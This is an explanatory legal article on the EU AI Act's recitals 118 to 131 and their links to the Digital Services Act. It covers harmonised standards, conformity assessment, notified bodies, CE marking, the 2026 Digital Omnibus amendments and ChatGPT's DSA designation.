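# EU AI Act recitals on standards, conformity assessment and the EU database

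## What these recitals do, and how the AI Act relates to the Digital Services Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Like other EU regulations, it opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislator's reasons, followed by articles, which contain the rules. Recitals 118 to 131 mostly concern how a company shows that an AI system meets the law. They cover which technical standards the company may rely on, who checks the system before sale, what mark the system carries and where the public can look it up. Recitals 118 to 120 instead concern the Digital Services Act (DSA), a related law that regulates online platforms and search engines.

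In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several of the articles that these recitals explain. The Omnibus has 47 recitals of its own and did not change the wording of the Act's original recitals. Some of the 2024 recitals therefore explain earlier versions of the articles.

### The legal force of a recital

A recital creates no duties. The usual authority for this is *Nilsson & Ors* (Case C-162/97, 1998), a Swedish criminal case about cattle breeding that reached the European Court of Justice. One question was whether the preamble to a directive could authorise national breeding rules. The Court answered that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the provisions of the act. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court added that a preamble also cannot support a reading clearly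 contrary to an article's wording.

Within those limits, courts and authorities read the articles in light of the recitals, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site. When an article is vague, a recital can settle which of two possible meanings the legislator intended, but it cannot override a clear article. If no corresponding article exists, the recital has nothing to interpret, which is the difficulty with recital 118.

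| Recital | Subject | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | AI embedded in very large platforms and search engines | None for the presumption; 75(1)(b) on supervision |
| 119 | AI systems that are themselves online services | None; the definition is in DSA Article 3(j) |
| 120 | Labelling of AI-generated content | 50(2) and 50(4) |
| 121 | Harmonised standards and common specifications | 40, 41 |
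| 122 | Presumptions for local data and for cybersecurity | 42 |
| 123 | Conformity assessment before sale or use | 43 |
| 124 | AI in products that already undergo assessment | 43(3) |
| 125 | Assessment by the provider or by a notified body | 43(1) and 43(2) |
| 126 | Requirements for notified bodies | 28 to 38 |
| 127 | Assessment bodies outside the EU | 39 |
| 128 | Substantial modification | 3(23), 43(4) |
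| 129 | CE marking | 48 |
| 130 | Emergency exceptions | 46 |
| 131 | EU database | 49, 71 |

### The product-safety model

Recitals 121 to 131 rely on a method the EU has long used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under this method, the law itself states only essential requirements. For high-risk AI systems, these are in Articles 8 to 15 and cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They are deliberately general. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

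Technical standards supply the figures and test methods. European standardisation organisations write them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which then publishes a reference to each accepted standard in the Official Journal. From then on, a system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, and a provider (whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name) may prove compliance another way, but must then do so without the presumption.

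The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows before sale or use that the system meets the requirements. For example, a firm that sells software for sorting job applications tests the software, compiles the technical file and carries out the assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the software in the EU database. A maker of certain biometric systems or medical devices may need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, to carry out the assessment instead.

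No public authority has approved the software at this point. Public control comes mostly afterwards, through market surveillance, when authorities can demand the file, test the system, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. This approach therefore depends on the provider's honesty and competence before sale and on the inspectors' resources afterwards.

### Two routes to high-risk status

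A system enters this machinery only if it counts as high-risk, and Article 6 provides two ways for that to happen.

One route to high-risk status runs through product law. Annex I of the Act lists existing EU laws on regulated products. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law also requires a third party to assess the product. Software that controls a safety function in a lift could qualify. EU legislators narrowed this route in 2026. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI that serves only convenience, user assistance, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also no longer meets the third-party assessment condition if it needs that assessment solely because of something like radio interference.

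The AI Act also treats the two sections of Annex I differently. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the Act's requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the requirements must be introduced through the sectoral legislation. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so AI in industrial machines will follow rules that the Commission must write into the Machinery Regulation.

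The other route, Article 6(2), depends on how a system is used. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The job-application software falls under this route. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion before sale.

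### The new dates

Annex III systems were due to come under the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026, and AI in Annex I products a year later. The legislator postponed both dates, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

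Under Article 113 as amended, the high-risk rules apply from **2 December 2027** to Annex III systems and from **2 August 2028** to AI in Annex I products. These dates are fixed and do not change again if the standards are late.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers (those who use a system professionally). The articles on standards, assessment, marking and registration are in Section 5, which the Omnibus did not postpone. They have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but there is almost nothing for them to apply to until the classification rules start, which matters mainly for registration.

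A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model if the provider lawfully sold at least one unit before that date and the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

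### Recital 118: a presumption without an article

The DSA places its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes their core duty, which is to assess and manage the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services (DSA Articles 34 and 35). Many of these services now contain AI systems, such as the Grok chatbot built into X, and both the DSA and the AI Act apply to such systems.

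*Recital 118* is meant to prevent duplicate work. AI systems and models embedded in a designated platform or search engine come under the DSA's risk-management framework, so authorities should presume that the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act are fulfilled. In the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, the presumption no longer applies if significant systemic risks not covered by the DSA emerge and are identified "in such models".

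No article of the AI Act repeats this presumption. Article 2(5) leaves the DSA's liability rules for intermediaries untouched, and the new Article 75(1)(b) settles who supervises AI in large platforms, but neither releases a provider from any obligation. The omission is significant because the legislator wrote presumptions into articles when it wanted them, including several in Articles 40 to 42. In 2026 it added another to Article 42, but none for the DSA. Under the added presumption, high-risk systems that satisfy the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

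Under the *Nilsson* principle, therefore, a platform cannot rely on recital 118 to avoid a duty that an article imposes. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited marketing AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. If a platform has covered this harm in its DSA risk assessment, the assessment would be useful evidence about its safeguards, but it would not be a defence if they were inadequate.

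The recital is still of some use where the AI Act leaves room for judgement, most naturally under Article 55, which obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The exception's reference to "models" suggests that the drafters had this duty in mind, though the recital does not name it. Article 55 leaves much of the method open, so an authority could reasonably accept a DSA risk assessment as part of the proof. But the company that built the model, which Article 55 binds, may not be the company that runs the platform, which the DSA binds. If they are different firms, it is hard to see why one firm's assessment should fulfil the other's duty.

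The scope of the exception is also uncertain. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the DSA's risk categories, which run from illegal content and fundamental rights to public security and mental wellbeing, as "broad and ambiguous". Read generously, they cover nearly everything, and the exception applies to almost nothing. But recital 110 of the AI Act lists dangers of another kind, including help with biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. These could be classed as "public security" risks, but they are properties of a model wherever it runs, while the DSA deals with a particular service in the Union.

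The Omnibus offers a more modest version of the same idea. Its recital 32 describes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits as the "first point of entry" for assessing AI in very large platforms, and preserves the power to investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The recital sets the order of assessment but does not presume that any obligations have been fulfilled. The European Commission had already started with the DSA in at least one case. Its list of designated services records an investigation of Grok and X's recommender systems, opened under the DSA on 26 January 2026.

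### Recital 119 and ChatGPT

Recital 118 concerns AI inside a platform, while Recital 119 covers AI systems that are themselves the online service. The legislator's example is a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single output combining different sources. Such a chatbot may be an online search engine under the DSA, which the legislator wants interpreted in a technology-neutral way.

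ChatGPT's search function fits every part of the example. If a user asks which trains will run during tomorrow's strike, the system searches the web, retrieves pages, combines them with what the model learned in training and writes one answer. If the same user asks for a birthday poem, the model normally answers from training alone, so the example no longer fits. The same product is therefore plainly a search engine for some requests but may not be one for others.

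In October 2025, after OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission was still assessing the figures and indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA if they formed part of an already designated service, Agence Europe reported. Recital 118 covers that case, but the eventual decision followed recital 119. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in its own right on 31 August 2026, as announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission's full press release calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

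The decision was based on 159.1 million monthly users, more than three times the threshold. Hajdari (2026) explains in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that this figure counts only users of the search function, averaged over the six months to March 2026. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. Hajdari gives the deadline as the end of November, but four months from 31 August is the end of December, which matches the Commission's "by January 2027". In early December 2026, ChatGPT is therefore designated, but its extra duties have not yet started. The general DSA rules for search engines already applied to it.

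Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the retrieval function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate the two. They add that DSA Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", which could well include the chat function. Their argument looks stronger on substance, since the model that converses also chooses, ranks and summarises the sources. The question remains open because the Commission's list of 6 November still showed the text of the decision as unpublished.

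The scope of any DSA designation of ChatGPT also matters for the AI Act. Whatever recital 118's presumption of compliance is worth, it can help OpenAI only for the parts of ChatGPT that the DSA's risk framework covers, so a narrower designation would leave less of ChatGPT under the presumption.

### Recital 120: labels as a tool for platforms

Recital 120 links the AI Act's transparency rules to platforms' duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to reduce systemic risks. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The legislator considers these duties particularly relevant to the DSA because platforms must address the effects of manipulated content on elections and public debate. The first official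 survey of systemic risks under the DSA covered generative AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

The intended process is that an image generator embeds a mark, a user uploads the image, and the platform's software detects the mark, then labels the image or limits its spread. The AI Act requires only the first step, since Article 50 does not oblige platforms to look for marks in what users upload. That obligation has to come from DSA Article 35, which includes prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures a very large platform may have to take. The process also fails if someone removes the mark or uses a generator that never added one.

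The marking duty is now fully in force. It began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, points out that this grace period covered only Article 50(2), so deployers of deepfake tools had no extra time.

### The AI Office's powers over AI in large platforms

The Omnibus changed enforcement more than recitals 118 to 120 would suggest. Article 75(1) now makes the AI Office, a department of the Commission, exclusively competent for two groups of AI systems. Point (a) covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same undertaking, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its exceptions include AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems of law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions. Point (b) covers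 systems that are, or form part of, a designated very large platform or search engine, and has no exceptions.

ChatGPT falls under both points because OpenAI builds both the model and the product. The argument over what the DSA designation covers therefore makes little difference to who supervises ChatGPT. Point (b) matters more for a platform that integrates another company's model. Under both points, the AI Office's competence covers the provider, and it covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. A bank that uses ChatGPT to screen loan applicants therefore stays under national supervision as a deployer.

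Articles 75a to 75c allow the AI Office to demand information, enter business premises, copy records, order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and make a company's commitments legally binding. It can impose the Act's fines, which reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices and 3% for most other breaches, and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. The Office is also responsible for the pre-sale checks on high-risk systems in these groups that need third-party assessment, and it must entrust those checks to notified bodies. Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, its work on these systems will mostly be enforcing the prohibitions and the transparency duties.

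The same conduct can also bring a DSA fine of up to 6% of turnover. Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, authorities should take earlier fines into account and respect the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The recital also allows them to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This condition is hard to reconcile with making the DSA assessment the first point of entry. The DSA requires very large platforms to publish their risk assessments and audit reports, but they may remove confidential material first, and a company under investigation has little reason to volunteer it.

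## Harmonised standards and common specifications

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 121*, standardisation should play a "key role" in helping providers comply. Article 40 therefore attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if suitable standards are missing. Article 42 adds narrower presumptions for local data and for cybersecurity.

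### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard starts with a Commission request that lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. For AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom. They had already founded a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards body.

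JTC 21's working groups write the draft. Commission officials attend as observers, and the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven were registered. The observers explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not vote or write the text. The finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through the national bodies. Those bodies then normally hold a formal vote, after which CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.

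At this point the standard has no legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission first reviews whether it covers the legal requirements, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Reviewers check, for example, whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. The Commission often relies on outside consultants for this work, but for AI it has chosen its own staff at the AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre. If the review is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and only this citation creates the presumption of conformity. A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

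According to the European Commission, the presumption moves the burden of proof to the authorities. If the maker of the job-application software designs its logs to a cited standard, an inspector who finds them inadequate must show why. The maker may design its logs another way, but must then prove that they satisfy Article 12. Each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption covers only the requirements matched there. Following a logging standard therefore creates no presumption about human oversight.

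### The requests and the delays

The Commission sent its first request for standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Act was still a proposal then, and a new request adapted to the final text replaced the first in 2025. The Commission wants standards in ten areas: risk management, data governance, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Under Article 40(2), the Commission must also request work on reducing the energy and other resources that AI systems consume, which is not among the ten areas.

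Under the original request, CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In February 2025, two months before the standards were due, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes what the two organisations' technical boards called exceptional measures, taken in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standards without a formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter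 of 2026.

Skipping the vote would defer comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard, so a text could be published with faults that its reviewers had already reported. The Commission's review would be the only remaining chance to catch them before citation.

### EN 18286 and the other drafts

The standard furthest along is EN 18286, on quality management, which covers the procedures a provider uses to keep its systems compliant from design to withdrawal. JTC 21 sent the draft to public enquiry in October 2025. The catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard appears not to have needed the shortcut. In June the entry listed 4 August 2026 as the publication date and marked the standard "Not Harmonized", meaning that the Commission had not cited it. Neither publication on that date nor any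 later citation has been confirmed. A provider who wants the presumption has to check the Official Journal for the reference, because the mention of the AI Act in the standard's title doesn't show that the Commission has cited it.

Even a cited standard might not give a presumption of conformity with every requirement. Recital 121 refers broadly to "the requirements of this Regulation", but the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* is narrower. For high-risk systems, it limits the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which are Articles 8 to 15. The duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3, so Article 40(1), read literally, gives no presumption for it.

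The Commission evidently assumes that it does, because it has examined whether an existing international standard could provide one. The Omnibus gives this view some support. It added a passage to Article 40(2) that requires the Commission to request standards that help providers comply jointly with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. A maker of medical devices, for example, could then follow one set of procedures for both. The passage mentions a presumption for Section 3, but it governs what the Commission must request, and the legislator did not change the presumption in paragraph 1.

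The risk-management standard, prEN 18228, is further behind. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 described it as a working draft, and the catalogue still listed it as under development in June 2026. The delay also affects EN 18286, which refers readers to prEN 18228 for more on fundamental rights and has an annex on how it works with the other harmonised standards. A provider can set up the procedures now, but some of the technical content is not yet available.

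The Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act by February 2026. If CEN and CENELEC meet their target for the remaining drafts, the Commission will have about eleven months to review and cite them before the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. Providers need part of that time to apply the standards. Without cited standards, providers of certain biometric systems also cannot use internal control.

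The standards now in preparation are only for high-risk systems, not for general-purpose AI models such as the large language models behind chatbots, although Article 40(2) provides for standardisation requests on these models "as applicable". Providers of general-purpose models can instead use a code of practice that the Commission has endorsed. The code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

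### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that has existed since 2023, unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and give management systems different purposes. It reached this view although using the standard would have saved JTC 21 a great deal of work, and although under recital 121 standards should reflect the state of the art.

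ISO/IEC 42001, like other ISO management standards, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and an organisation manages it in pursuit of objectives it sets itself. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose the job-application software wrongly rejects one in fifty of the applicants with a gap in their employment history. Under the ISO standard, a company could conclude that this rate is acceptable for its business. The company must consider effects on individuals, but it largely decides how much weight to give them. Under the Act, the provider must reduce the risk to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is acceptable, whatever its own objectives.

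In the draft of EN 18286, quality means compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. The draft includes procedures for reporting serious incidents and for consulting people whose rights a system may affect. An annex compares it with ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause, so companies that already use that standard can keep much of their existing management system.

### When the Commission may write its own rules

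Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as cited standards, but the Commission adopts them itself, through an implementing act on which the member states vote. Recital 121 calls them an "exceptional fall back solution". Article 41, as published by ai-act-law.eu, allows them only if two conditions are met. The standardisation process must have one of four listed defects, and the Official Journal must contain no reference to a relevant standard, with none expected "within a reasonable period".

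| Possible defect under Article 41(1) | Position for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| No standards organisation accepted the request | Does not apply, since CEN and CENELEC accepted it |
| The standards did not arrive by the deadline | Very probably applies |
| The standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights | Open until the Commission has reviewed the finished texts |
| The standards do not comply with the request | Open for the same reason |

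The missed deadline is therefore probably enough to satisfy the part about defects. One technical doubt remains, because the 2025 request repealed the 2023 one, so only the newer request's dates matter. But the Commission wrote in February 2026 that it was "concerned by the delay", and it would find it hard to argue that the standards had arrived on time.

Whether a citation can be expected is harder to determine. With EN 18286 approved and the other drafts due by the end of 2026, the Commission can say that it expects references soon. The Omnibus has strengthened that position because a citation in mid-2027, which would have come far too late for providers under the original dates, looks reasonable under the new ones. If the risk-management draft slips by another year, the Commission can no longer make this argument for that requirement.

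Under Recital 121, if a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take this into account before it contemplates common specifications. Article 41 does not include this consideration. The recital cannot add a condition to the article, but it can guide the Commission's discretion, because under Article 41 the Commission only "may" act. Complexity plausibly explains at least part of the delay, since JTC 21 has to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests that work for both exam-marking software and credit scoring. But complexity would excuse almost any delay in this field, so the recital cannot sensibly mean that the Commission must wait indefinitely.

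The Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it would replace deficient standards with common specifications. The Commission answered that it was "not planning" to develop any at that stage. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish its work because, it said, the standardisation process produces specifications that reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Guidance would be quicker to issue, but it would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

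The Commission could also have cited two legal obstacles, but it did not. Article 41 did not apply until August 2026. It also requires the Commission to consult the Act's advisory forum, a body of outside stakeholders, when drafting common specifications, and the forum did not meet until 19 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Both obstacles are now gone. Another remains for general-purpose models, because Article 41 requires the Commission to request a standard first and it has not requested one.

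Common specifications would also be less voluntary than standards. A provider who departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, whereas Article 40 has no such rule for harmonised standards. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a standard on the same requirements. A company could therefore adapt its systems to the specifications and have to review those systems a year or two later, which is a practical reason for the Commission to adopt specifications sparingly.

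### Local data and cybersecurity certificates

Recital 122 and Article 42 provide presumptions of conformity that do not depend on JTC 21's standards. Under Article 42(1), authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with Article 10(4) if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting in which it will be used. Article 10(4) requires the data to take account of the particular features of that setting. The condition for the presumption is nearly identical to the requirement, so a provider who can prove the condition has more or less proved compliance already.

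The presumption also covers very little of Article 10. If the job-application software is meant for Portugal and has been trained and tested on Portuguese applications, it is presumed to comply with Article 10(4). But that data may reflect past employers' preference for men in technical jobs. The provider must still look for and correct such bias under Article 10(2), which the presumption does not cover.

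Under Article 42(2), authorities presume that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under a scheme based on the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and the scheme's reference is published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers. Article 15 includes attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data to change how a model behaves. A certificate that covers only encryption and access control would create no presumption about those attacks. According to Recital 122, the schemes remain voluntary and the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply in full. The newer presumption based on the Cyber Resilience Act likewise covers only cybersecurity.

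### The dispute over who writes the standards

It matters who writes a cited standard, because the standard largely determines what a company has to do in practice. Two judgments of the European Court of Justice have shaped the debate over these standards. *James Elliott Construction* (Case C-613/14, 2016) arose from stone fill that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, and that it may therefore interpret such standards. It also pointed to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations. In *Public.Resource.Org* (Case C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit groups wanted free copies of standards, mainly on toy safety, that the standards bodies sell. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies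 to them.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied on both judgments in a complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, make consultants name their clients, and make the minutes and working documents public. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the work and wanted a better balance of interests. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations. Their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or affiliations unless the official minutes include them or the person concerned agrees.

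JTC 21's own survey gives a different picture of its membership. A task group sent out the questionnaire in March 2025, and the Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This does not refute the complaint, because the "independents" may include self-employed consultants working for technology companies. The complainants wanted consultants to disclose such work. Outsiders cannot check for it, and the Commission says that even its own officials can see only which national body appointed each expert.

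Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation has led the task group on inclusiveness since 2023. The EU pays for part of this participation through annual grants, which average €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions and cover work on all standards, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process, which are much smaller problems for a large technology company.

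The Commission defended secrecy during drafting by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. Drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so in its view *Public.Resource.Org* does not cover them, and disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's reading of the judgment is fair, since the judgment rests on the legal effects of the finished standards. But the public may still have a strong interest in the drafts, just as it can read legislative proposals even though they have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman observed in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had left this question open.

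The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude companies that make AI systems and, with them, much of the expertise. This is a good argument against that rule, but not against publishing the experts' affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

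The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case (1974/2025/MIK) on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, meaningfully reviewed standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She also stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways the Commission could encourage the organisations to be more open. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, but it has some leverage if it wants to follow them, because it already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on who takes part in the AI work and gives them grants for that work.

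### The proposed standardisation regulation

More openness may eventually become a legal duty. In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, on which Articles 40 and 41 depend. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open source software, Adach (2026) lists reasons for the revision, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, difficulty accessing them, and a system that adapts slowly to software. The proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, has provisions on common specifications, and provides for a Chief Standardisation Officer. It would also speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*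 (2026).

Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. JTC 21 is due to finish its first set of AI standards well before they do, under the existing confidentiality rules, so any new transparency duties are more likely to affect later versions.

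## Conformity assessment and notified bodies

Under recital 123, every high-risk system should undergo a conformity assessment before sale or use, and Article 43 sets out which procedure the provider must follow. For most high-risk systems, cited standards only make compliance easier to prove, but for biometric systems they also determine whether the provider may assess its own product or needs an outside assessor.

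### Finding the right procedure

The rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*, read with the 2026 amendments, work as follows:

1. If the system is a product, or a safety component of one, under a law in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in that law. The assessment then also covers the AI Act's requirements.
2. If the system instead falls under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every listed area except biometrics, the provider uses internal control.
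3. If it is a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III, the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body, but only if it has applied cited standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

Some systems fall under both annexes, such as a medical device that recognises emotions to help diagnose depression. The European Union made clear in the Omnibus that the provider of such a system follows the product procedure.

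### A tool that ranks job applicants

The job-application software falls under point 4 of Annex III, so its maker uses internal control. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the steps. The maker verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to check that the software meets Articles 8 to 15. It also verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation.

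Suppose the maker's tests show that the software ranks applicants with foreign degrees below equally qualified applicants with Portuguese degrees. The maker corrects this and decides whether the correction is sufficient. No outsider reviews that decision before sale, and Annex VI does not require the people who check the software to be different from those who built it.

### Face recognition at a casino

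A casino wants its cameras to check the face of everyone who enters against photographs of gamblers it has banned. This is remote biometric identification, because the system identifies people at a distance without their active involvement. The system's provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied the standards cited by the Commission. If it leaves out any part of a standard, it needs a notified body. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

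Until the Commission cites the necessary standards or adopts common specifications, every provider of such a system needs a notified body. Citing EN 18286 alone would not change this, because that standard covers quality management and the condition concerns Articles 8 to 15.

Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation. It may inspect the training and test data as far as its task requires, and may ask for further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out its own. It may access the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

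After issuing the certificate, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the AI system again during those audits. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) points out that internal control has no equivalent to this continuing surveillance.

The provider can normally choose its notified body. But if it intends the system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For national authorities this will usually be a data protection authority, and for EU institutions it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. Most police and migration systems, such as tools that help examine asylum applications, fall under points 6 and 7 of Annex III, so their providers use internal control, which does not involve a notified body. When a market surveillance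 authority does act as the notified body, it also supervises the system after approving it, and may have to admit that its own assessment was wrong.

A notified body that assesses a system for the AI Office acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider pays it. The Omnibus leaves unclear how this arrangement fits with the police rule when a company sells the police a biometric system it built on its own general-purpose model.

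### AI in a medical device

Software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans is a medical device, and the Medical Devices Regulation requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements together with the medical ones, so the maker does not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The checks include whether the training scans represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the software.

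Recital 124 justifies this arrangement as a way to avoid duplicate assessments. The AI Act should therefore not affect the "specific logic, methodology or general structure" of assessment under product law. The 2024 version of Article 43(3) largely followed this principle. It supplemented the product procedures with rules on examining technical documentation, but did not add an assessment of quality management.

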